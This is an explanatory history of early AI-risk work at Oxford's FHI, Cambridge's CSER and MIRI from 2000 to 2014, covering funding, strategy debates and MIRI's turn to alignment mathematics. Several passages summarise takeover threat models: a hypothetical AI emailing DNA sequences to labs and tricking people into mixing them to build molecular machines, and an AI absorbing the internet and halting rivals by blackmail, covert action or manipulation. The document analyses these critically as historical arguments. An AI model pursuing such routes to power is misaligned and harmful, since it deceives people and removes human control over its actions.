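# Early AI governance research at Oxford and Cambridge and MIRI's focus on technical research

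## The institutions and the kinds of work they divided

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two main branches. Technical alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Three small organisations did much of the early work in one or the other: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California. Between about 2012 and 2018, the two university institutes began to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. MIRI turned to the mathematics of alignment in 2013 and left most other work to them.

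### The basic terms

All three organisations worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A plague that killed a third of humanity would not count if civilisation recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed few people. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study that the university submitted to the 2021 national assessment of British research, describes CSER's subject somewhat differently, as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse", and a collapse need not be permanent.

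Technical alignment research starts from the difficulty of specifying objectives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook, described the problem in a passage that MIRI quoted to the US government in 2016. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. For example, a delivery scheduler that optimises only for speed would give drivers no time to sleep, because its designer left sleep out of the objective.

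MIRI sorted the research on this problem into three kinds. Value specification is the design of objectives that capture what people want. High reliability covers methods for making a system verifiably pursue its objective. Error tolerance covers ways to survive design mistakes, such as building an agent that its operators can shut down and that has no incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown. In its early years MIRI called its own research of this kind "Friendly AI research". MIRI (2013) used "Friendly AI" to mean a "stably self-improving AI with humane values".

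Even if researchers solved all of these problems, developers would still have to use the solutions, perhaps losing time while their competitors skipped them. MIRI similarly told the US government that engineers who fear losing a race have more reason to cut corners on safety. Problems of this kind belong to AI governance. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who worked at FHI, dates that name to 2017, when the institute launched its Governance of AI Program. Before then, much of the same thinking was called strategy.

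Two other kinds of work span this division. Technical AI governance is technical work that serves governance, such as evaluating models, verifying agreements or monitoring computing power. Field-building means creating a research area by setting an agenda, raising funds, training people, founding organisations and persuading other researchers that the topic is worth studying.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

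The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and to the Oxford Martin School, a university body that supports research across disciplines. James Martin, the school's benefactor, provided the institute's initial funding, for three years. In those early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. At its peak, just before the 2020 pandemic, it had about 40 staff.

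Sandberg attributes 60% of the income from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to private donors and 20% to Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether its industry's shared catastrophe models created a risk of their own. The sums he gives for these sources total roughly £4 million. His breakdown seems to exclude a $1.8 million award in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, and a €2 million award from the European Research Council.

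Bostrom's group had to satisfy two audiences with different demands. Academic colleagues expected papers they could recognise as scholarship. Outside faculty sat on the appointment panels, which limited whom the group could hire, and researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The Martin School, under Ian Goldin, wanted researchers to answer the question "so what?" by explaining how their work could change anything. Where they had a good answer, the school would support policy outreach anywhere in the world. FHI's researchers therefore had a standing reason to think about policy well before AI policy was a subject of its own.

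Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, later expanded the institute with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, but it had no power to change the hiring rules. A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity and its hiring freezes, though he writes as an insider and warns that his history is not unbiased. Still, the unspent money shows that the institute had some constraint other than funding.

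### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded CSER in November 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The economist Partha Dasgupta chaired it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director, and Sandberg says he played a large part in establishing the centre.

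For some time, CSER existed mainly as a set of distinguished names. Of the researchers listed in the University of Cambridge's case study, Price and Dasgupta held Cambridge posts before the centre opened, and the others started in April 2015 or later. The list covers contributors to particular research, not all staff, but MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) also suggests that CSER had yet to hire researchers. It describes CSER as a future home for strategy research only "if they hire researchers".

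The university names no funders for CSER in the case study. Open Philanthropy describes Tallinn as a major MIRI donor who later co-founded CSER and FLI.

As for whom the centre had to satisfy, the case study is itself good evidence. British universities submit to a periodic assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, whose results help to decide how much public research money each receives. Cambridge entered CSER under philosophy, and the entry had to show sound research together with an effect outside academia. Influence on policy thus earned CSER academic credit. (The same arrangement gave the university every reason to describe that influence generously, so its claims need some caution even where it attached testimonials.)

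### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is the oldest of the three and the only one outside a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose given on its early tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

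Yudkowsky worked alone at the institute from 2000 to 2004, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director when the institute changed strategy in 2013, and Nate Soares succeeded him in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023.

The institute is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Yudkowsky announced this with evident relief in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, since it meant that donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. US law limits how much such a charity may lobby for legislation, and MIRI acknowledged in its January 2024 strategy update that this restricts its policy programmes somewhat. But a charity may still study policy and publish its findings, so MIRI's legal status cannot explain why it did so little of that.

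Private donors funded MIRI, 4,813 of them over its whole history according to its *Top Contributors*. Open Philanthropy gave the most, $15.9 million, followed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with $5.4 million. Tallinn has given $1.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists Peter Thiel's foundation among donors of at least $500,000.

These totals are misleading about the years when the institutions divided the work. In 2014 MIRI set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million and relied on summer and winter fundraising drives. A giving day that May brought in about $110,000, plus some $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. Muehlhauser expected few grants that year, and little from corporate sponsors, because the research had almost no near-term commercial use.

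In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda, whose technical quality it had found difficult to evaluate. In 2017, it recommended another $3.75 million over three years. MIRI could follow an unusual line of mathematics for as long as donors trusted its judgement, and no faculty had to approve its appointments. But it also had no equivalent of the Martin School to ask what governments might do with the results.

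Private donors supported research at the universities as well as at MIRI. James Martin's gift to Oxford was private money, by 2017 Open Philanthropy was funding both FHI and MIRI, and Tallinn was involved with both MIRI and CSER. The institutions differed in how far removed researchers were from their donors.

### Four kinds of work under the name of policy

Whether MIRI avoided policy while Oxford and Cambridge took it up depends on what "policy" means, because people use the word for at least four activities.

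Strategy research is the analysis of how AI development is likely to unfold and which actions would improve the outcome. Its questions include how quickly a self-improving AI system might gain in ability and which interventions available today look most promising. Such work may not involve governments at all. MIRI did strategy research too. It said that its staff researcher Carl Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on it, the same year the institute moved its main effort to mathematics. It was mid-2014 before MIRI planned to finish a few pending strategy projects and leave most of the rest to FHI.

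Policy research is narrower. It covers what a government, a company or an international body should do, and it results in a publication. The claim about MIRI is closest to true for this kind of work. In 2013, MIRI divided its research into three kinds: Friendly AI research, strategic research, and "expository" research, which meant writing up existing ideas clearly. The design of laws or institutions was not a category. Some strategic papers may overlap with policy, but MIRI had no programme for policy research.

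Policy engagement means dealing directly with governments and other decision-makers, through work such as briefings, submissions and drafting. In one Cambridge example, Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, and her co-authors published a research paper in 2018 recommending a group in the British Parliament to speak for future generations. CSER researchers then turned to engagement, which took quite different skills: they set up the group with members of both Houses, and the centre hosted its secretariat for the first year.

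MIRI also engaged with government on AI at least once. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) recounts that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a series of workshops that year and asked the public for information on AI. In its submission, MIRI urged policymakers to encourage technical safety research and to give AI designers incentives to cooperate, so as to discourage a race. It also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", citing experts' uncertainty about the future of AI and the good that AI research could do. MIRI's advice was mostly to hold back, which is different from avoiding policymakers, though a loose use of "policy" hides the difference.

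Public outreach covers talks, books, conferences and media work for a general audience, and MIRI's emphasis on it has changed over time. As Open Philanthropy understood it, MIRI spent several years before 2013 mainly explaining the problems of AI safety to the public and to intellectuals, partly through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI cut this work back in 2013 but reversed course a decade later, and it now ranks communication and policy above research.

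A single work can fall under more than one of these headings. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) began as a chapter on AI in a planned book about existential risk, grew into a long work of strategy research, and became a bestseller that did more for public outreach than most campaigns do.

Why did three organisations that shared donors, acquaintances and a fear of the same catastrophe divide the work this way? Did that division create the separate fields of technical alignment and AI governance, or would they have developed separately anyway?

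## Two early views of who could make AI safe, 2000 to 2012

Years before the three organisations divided the work, two of their founders had published different views on who could make advanced AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) expected the outcome to depend on the first group to build a sufficiently powerful AI, so he wanted a careful group to be first. Nick Bostrom wanted societies to influence the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive, which requires many parties to coordinate. The two men nevertheless shared more premises than the later separation of their institutes suggests.

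The Singularity Institute favoured a small group from the start. *The Plan to Singularity*, the document that proposed creating the institute, includes a note written after July 2000 that revised the plan. A private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, and it might be unnecessary to start an AI industry, which the original plan had called for. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the design features that he thought would make such an AI benevolent. He made his fullest case for leaving the job to one group in 2008.

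### Strategies for everyone, for a majority and for one group

Yudkowsky made that case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or small group can defeat it catastrophically. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.

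He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but only for people who have decades to build a movement and some luck with events outside their control. He warned that history books over-represent the movements that achieved something. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising $100 million is hard, but he considered it vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

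Yudkowsky held that the properties of AI determine which strategies can work, so a local strategy is not right just because it takes fewer resources. In his view, people can no more choose which strategies work than they can choose the speed of light. He described four possible situations.

| Could one hostile AI cause a global catastrophe? | What could friendly AI do about it? | Who would have to succeed? |
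|---|---|---|
| No | A majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones | A majority of developers |
| No | One friendly AI, together with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones | One group, with a fairly easy task |
| Yes, if it is the first AI past some key threshold | The first AI past that threshold, if friendly, could prevent or disarm hostile ones | One group, with an extremely hard task |
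| Yes, even against friendly AIs | No AI could stop people from building one AI after another | Everyone |

In the first of these situations, Yudkowsky suggested that a law might require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose systems caused damage. Some mistakes would still happen, but the friendly majority could contain them. In the last situation, he thought humanity was doomed, because repeated attempts would eventually lead to disaster.

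He bet on the situation in the third row, which he called a first-mover effect. One group could then in principle do everything necessary, but it had to get the design right on its first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. MIRI's 2017 strategic argument started from a similar picture.

### The premises behind the local strategy

The case for a first-mover effect starts from the premise that an AI could become far more capable very quickly, a scenario now usually called fast takeoff. Yudkowsky took the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated how abrupt this could be with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium.

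The important quantity in a reactor is *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi let the pile run at *k* = 1.0006. The average neutron lived for about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. The reaction therefore doubled every two minutes, although the physicists had added the material slowly and steadily for weeks. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to self-improvement. If each improvement led on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement would start a chain that stopped after about 1,700, whereas at 1.0006 the chain would have no natural end.

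The analogy shows that steady effort can produce a sudden jump, but not that AI research has a threshold of this kind. Fermi could calculate that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, whereas nobody had a comparable measurement for self-improvement. The equivalent of *k* could also fall if each improvement made the next one harder to find, and the chain could then slow down. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the outcome precisely from a confirmed theory. He still thought sharp jumps were the most probable outcome, partly because human ancestors seem to have made one. Natural selection worked on their brains at a roughly steady rate, yet their effect on the world grew enormously within a few tens of thousands of years. This is a single case, and accumulated culture may account for much of that growth.

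The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of FHI, debated the subject with Yudkowsky in a long series of essays. They disagreed chiefly over whether rapid growth could happen inside one project or would spread across many. This question matters more for strategy than the speed of growth does, because if many developers improved together, even very quickly, perhaps none would gain the lead that a first-mover effect requires.

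Yudkowsky also argued that his approach would work if takeoff turned out to be slow. He reasoned that an AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly through gradual growth, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. If no jump came, his side could switch to making a majority of AIs friendly. This argument works well enough for the engineering, but much less well for the politics. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades of movement-building, and a group that spent those decades on mathematics would have lost the time it needed to build a movement.

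A second premise is that the lead would be decisive. Yudkowsky illustrated how an AI without a body might acquire power by imagining one that thinks a million times faster than a person. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials they send back. The resulting proteins form a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. He guessed that this might take a week, and presented it as one of many routes that a smarter mind would find. That timeline would require wet chemistry to work almost at the first try. He replied to such objections that an AI whose path is blocked will look for another. This is reasonable, but it also makes the premise difficult to test.

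If the premise holds, the first AI removes the need for coordination only because it can overrule everyone else, so a private team would be making a decision for the whole world without asking anyone. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI absorbs the internet and then stops or slows rival projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or social manipulation. Yudkowsky saw part of the danger. He compared a programmer who built a favourite political system into an AI with the early communists, most of whom sincerely expected their revolution to make people happy. He proposed programming the ends and letting the AI revise its beliefs about the means as it learned more. This protects against mistakes about how the world works but leaves open who should choose the ends, which people concerned with governance would regard as the larger question.

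A small team would also have to build safe AI before careless competitors built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky thought there was hope of this because he expected safe AI to come from deep understanding, not from large computers that a small group could not afford. But he also wrote that more computing power lets people build AI with less understanding and does nothing to make it friendly. This weakens the case for a small team, because each year of cheaper computers would help careless competitors more than the careful team.

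*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* raises another objection, that powerful countries would not let private AI research continue indefinitely. At some point the US military would confiscate the team's project, unless it was already ahead in secret. The exceptions include developers who hide or move to a safe haven, and a takeoff that surprises everyone. The small team's chances therefore depend heavily on a fast takeoff, because slower and more visible progress gives a government more time to notice and step in.

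Yudkowsky had doubts about regulation mainly because computers are everywhere. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, which come from large installations. He thought the raw materials for AI were already in wristwatches, phones and dishwashers, and that only a lack of knowledge kept the world out of danger. He doubted that limits on supercomputers would help, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", and he expected the entire AI community to fight them. He would not have put much effort into opposing such limits himself, though, because he did not think the "good guys" would need supercomputers.

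He conceded that rules could effectively control a small set of extremely expensive computers, so his objection holds only if dangerous AI can run on ordinary ones. If the first dangerous systems needed scarce and costly hardware, the sites that house it would be about as conspicuous as the isotope centrifuges he contrasted with AI. Later proposals to monitor computing power are based on that possibility.

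Yudkowsky objected to majoritarian strategies because they are slow, expensive and uncertain. His argument did not assume that governments could never understand the problem. The closest he came to saying so was in the chapter's conclusion, where he remarked that human institutions have not historically shown the competence to push every such risk close to zero. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, avoided nuclear war, but with close calls. He was blunter in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), where he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

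The chapter contains better evidence for pessimism about governments than either remark. Yudkowsky searched the technical literature in the mid-2000s and found almost no discussion of making advanced AI friendly, with a section in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook among the rare exceptions. A minister who wanted advice would have had hardly anyone to ask outside Yudkowsky's small circle. But recruiting more researchers could change that.

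### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom (2002) set out a different approach in *Existential Risks*. He surveyed the main existential risks and judged that putting the probability of disaster below 25% would be "misguided". The views were his own, since Oxford's FHI did not yet exist and he was in the philosophy department at Yale when the paper appeared.

Bostrom's policy proposals started from the view, which Yudkowsky shared, that a feasible and commercially valuable technology is probably impossible to prevent. Bostrom wrote that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult as long as the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a self-replicating machine that could consume the biosphere.

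He argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. His policy of differential technological development means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean favouring vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible. In molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom, defences should be in place before many independent powers acquire the means of attack.

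Bostrom combined his proposal with others that involve states, because a laboratory can speed up work on a vaccine by itself but cannot slow down work on a weapon that other laboratories want to build. Reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including those who contribute nothing, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to the rest. He asked for an international framework to share the cost, and for more public awareness so that political debate about countermeasures could begin. He also pointed out that national laws would be inadequate on their own if less scrupulous countries went ahead anyway.

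Bostrom argued that coordination could require force, even against a state that has attacked nobody. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, a device that can make almost any structure from a detailed specification, and that designs for a destructive replicator were already on the internet. Responsible countries should then agree to limit the use of assemblers, monitor compliance, and put pressure on countries that refuse to join. If persuasion failed, they should use force as a last resort, and Bostrom suggested compensating the people of the offending country.

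The proposal shows how much governments might have to do under his approach. Its weakness is that states would have to agree on which technology is dangerous and who is responsible enough to hold it. Bostrom acknowledged that how much "we" can influence the sequence depends on how one defines "we". Still, he considered it an advantage when "countries we identify as responsible" make advances that help attack and defence equally. A rival government could apply the same rule in its own favour, and the policy would then lead to the arms race it was meant to prevent.

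Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world could end, such as one that converts the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. But he wanted superintelligence to arrive early, before nanotechnology. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a successful one could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main reservation was that it might be important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier. His paper contains a detailed scheme of treaties, monitoring and force for nanotechnology, but no comparable programme for governing AI.

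Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic agreed on both points. He preferred friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, and he advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or delay. In his classification, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and abandoning one altogether usually requires everybody to take part.

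The Singularity Institute's technical research can be seen as one half of Bostrom's policy of differential technological development. It tried to speed up the discovery of knowledge that would make AI safe, which a few people with donations could attempt. The other half, slowing the development of dangerous AI, needed governments or at least the cooperation of rival developers. Someone could therefore accept the whole policy and still conclude that only the first half was worth a small organisation's time.

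### Traffic between Oxford and the Singularity Institute

The two groups knew each other well. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments on his 2002 paper. When Bostrom began to assemble *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he took two chapters from Yudkowsky, the one on AI and another on the psychological biases that distort judgement of disasters. In *Two draft papers*, an email to futurist and AI mailing lists, Yudkowsky asked readers to point out any gross mistakes while he could still correct them.

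The finished volume involved people from both groups and a future co-founder of a third. Bostrom, at FHI, edited it with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. The acknowledgements include Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute by 2011. Martin Rees, who helped found CSER four years later, wrote the foreword and urged readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction, including superintelligent machines.

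Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI and the Singularity Institute shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote and debated takeoff. The Oxford philosophers and the Institute's staff often disagreed, but they were discussing the same questions.

Like researchers at Oxford, Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, considered what governments could do about AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) began with an existing dispute over regulation. Several writers wanted regulation to slow AI down so that there would be more time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined ways in which controlling intelligent software differs from controlling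 nuclear weapons.

In 2008 Yudkowsky had cited the differences between computers and uranium as a reason to expect little from controls. A year later a colleague investigated the comparison in a paper that would now count as AI governance research. One researcher's paper is weak evidence of an institute-wide policy programme, but it shows that the Singularity Institute did not consider the subject beneath its attention.

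Shulman and Armstrong (2011) continued in this direction with a paper on states racing towards an intelligence explosion. Stuart Armstrong was then at the company InhibOx. He later joined FHI, where he and Shulman worked with Bostrom on the 2013 formal race model that *AI arms race* summarises. Bostrom in turn worked with Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran MIRI, on an introduction to the technical problem, *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014).

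### What the Singularity Institute planned in 2011

The institute released its own plan on 26 August 2011 as part of an effort to become more transparent, according to MIRI's *Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). The announcement to the institute's online community, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), gives particular credit to Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) defines the institute's mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which would allow almost any kind of work. The institute proposed to do this by solving open research problems, mobilising people and money, and running itself better. The research was to be mainly Friendly AI theory, with researchers recruited from universities and from mathematics and programming competitions. The plan also included estimates of current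 AI risk and detailed models of the paths to an intelligence explosion, which are strategy research rather than mathematics.

Much of the plan concerned the public. The institute intended to continue the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people, and to cultivate LessWrong, an online community on rationality with over 100,000 visitors a month. It also planned to produce articles and videos and to approach the media. Its four priorities for 2011 and 2012 were "public-facing" research, outreach together with education and fundraising, better organisation, and the Summit. It hoped more publications would improve its credibility and so help it raise money and attract talented researchers.

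The institute did not plan to approach governments, draft rules or study what rules might work. Two years after Shulman's paper, arms control was not among its projects. The institute therefore had no policy programme to abandon when it changed course in 2013, only outreach and strategy research to cut back.

The plan also gives some idea of how far the institute was from the local strategy Yudkowsky had recommended. He had used $100 million as his example of what a concentrated effort might raise. In 2011 the institute said that if its annual fundraising grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for gifted students, offer prizes for solving important problems, and host professors on sabbatical. If fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI research. Earlier that year, Open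 Philanthropy (2011) recorded that he was going to an AI conference hoping to make the connections needed to build a Friendly AI team "down the line".

In the plan, the institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. This was arguably correct, since FHI had a wider remit. The institute did not treat Oxford as a competitor. It also hoped to use the extra money to run workshops on AI, perhaps with "sympathetic organizations", of which it named only FHI.

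## How MIRI narrowed to technical research, 2013 to 2014

By April 2013, MIRI had largely met the short-term goals of its 2011 plan and had handed over two of its three main activities, leaving research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which MIRI spun off, took over MIRI's courses on clear thinking. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education provider, acquired the Singularity Summit, although MIRI still helped to run it.

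Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent dozens of hours between January and March deciding what to do next, and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. That April, MIRI announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

### The research MIRI chose

With this decision, MIRI favoured Friendly AI research over its strategic and expository research. The expository work consisted mostly of writing up strategic ideas that experts had shared only in conversation or in old mailing lists. In its review of 2013, MIRI conceded that the line between strategic and expository research is fuzzy.

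Within Friendly AI research, MIRI also separated philosophy from mathematics. It classified extrapolating human values as a philosophy problem because nobody could yet state the problem precisely. Extrapolating values roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI hoped to turn such problems into mathematics over time, much as Claude Shannon turned the vague idea of information into a measurable quantity in 1948.

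MIRI's usual example of a problem that was already precise enough is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Before it replaces itself with an improved version that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever its successor proves safe is safe. T would then have to prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for every relevant statement P. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for statements it already proves. So the AI cannot prove in general that its successor's proofs are reliable, even though both use T. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

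MIRI planned to work on such problems at small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each. Workshops were a cheaper way than hiring to learn how to produce this research. Four people had attended the first, in November 2012. They found a partial way around a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, which shows that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their system assigns probabilities to sentences and can describe its own probabilities, though not with infinite precision.

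### Why MIRI left the other work to others

MIRI said it cut outreach because it doubted that more publicity would add much and thought the universities would do the job better. FHI had increased its outreach on AI, CSER was beginning to do the same, and both had a prestige that MIRI could not match. As evidence, MIRI cited the press coverage CSER received in November 2012, when the centre had barely opened.

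This is a good argument for leaving press outreach to Oxford and Cambridge, and later events supported it. MIRI did less outreach in 2014 than before, yet it judged that public discussion of its main concerns had "massively increased", and it gave most of the credit to others. These included Elon Musk, who was not backed by a university, so academic prestige was only part of the explanation. Prestige is a weaker reason to give up strategic research, which depends more on good ideas than on press coverage.

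MIRI still valued strategic research and spent a minority of its budget on it, but more funding could not easily increase the amount of it. Very few people could do it well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because the experts had not written down most of what they knew. MIRI was partly responsible, since several of those experts worked there. More expository research was the obvious remedy, but MIRI decided not to invest much in it. It thought it had already explained the basics well enough, and it expected a forthcoming survey article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to cover much of the rest.

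MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. In economics, a group has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less of other work to do it than other groups would. It may therefore do well to specialise in that work even if another group would be better at everything. As evidence, MIRI said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory and that its workshops made it a hub for other researchers.

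That evidence shows MIRI was ahead in the mathematics, but it doesn't show what MIRI gave up by focusing on it. MIRI also employed Shulman, one of the few people good at strategy, and together with FHI it had an "uncommonly large backlog" of strategic ideas that nobody had explained in print. The stronger argument for MIRI's choice is that FHI's philosophers could do strategic research and get a hearing for it, so MIRI's strategy work was easier to replace than its mathematics. Even so, MIRI was comparing itself only with the handful of organisations that already cared about the problem, and not with the thousands of AI researchers who might come to care.

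MIRI also focused on technical research because academics could engage with it more easily. Strategic research on AI crosses several disciplines, is unavoidably speculative and depends on assumptions that many researchers do not share, but a mathematician can work on a precise problem without accepting any of those assumptions. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers read it and commented within hours.

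MIRI soon found that interest in its research did not easily turn into results. In June 2014 it reported that newcomers had difficulty contributing at its workshops and needed better tutorials and more time. It also noticed that the people who contributed most had read and been influenced by Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. MIRI had turned to mathematics partly because mathematicians would not need to share its outlook, but the most productive contributors apparently did share it.

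### Yudkowsky's reasons and Muehlhauser's

On 27 October 2013 three outsiders questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky says he called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

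Yudkowsky argued, much as he had in his earlier work, that MIRI should solve the problem because nobody else was doing so. He had never had much hope of approaching some AI project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, far more than any existing project did. They did not have to be MIRI, but he was gathering a community to do research and did not particularly expect it to influence anyone else.

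Muehlhauser agreed that somebody had to start on the technical work, but he was less certain than Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, and most of his reasons would have held even if other people had been working on the problem. He thought that only technical research could answer some strategic questions. For example, an AI whose values are nearly right might be worse for humanity than one that is indifferent to people, and he did not expect to learn how large that danger was "from a philosopher's chair". He also thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that some of them would later turn to strategy. To encourage this, he was having workshop participants read a draft of *Superintelligence*. He also pointed out that FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford now did the strategy research, rationality training and community-building that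 had once occupied MIRI.

In an online discussion the same year, Muehlhauser wrote that he doubted MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted the research to be available when advanced AI was near, whoever was building it. This was close to the plan Yudkowsky had little hope for, and it could work only if the builders were willing to listen. Muehlhauser's version of the strategy therefore relied heavily on the outreach that MIRI was leaving to other people, much more than Yudkowsky's did.

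There was little evidence yet for Muehlhauser's other reasons. When a critic asked in a separate online discussion what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser replied that there was very little so far, because MIRI had not been running them for long. His example of a recruit who moved from technical work to strategy was Paul Christiano, who first became interested through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's opinion, one of the most useful strategists. This single case suggests that a new strategist needs a great deal of an experienced strategist's time. Technical work also cannot answer every strategic question. It may show how hard it is to make an AI safe, but not whether two governments would agree to wait until somebody had done so.

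### The guests' objections

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the right skills, and he was not convinced that developers had to build safety in from the start. He described a trade-off between technical work and outreach. Building safety in from the start requires the least technical work, but researchers need to do much more outreach to persuade developers to do it. The more technical work researchers do, the later developers can add the results. This was awkward for MIRI, which believed that safety had to come first but had just cut its outreach.

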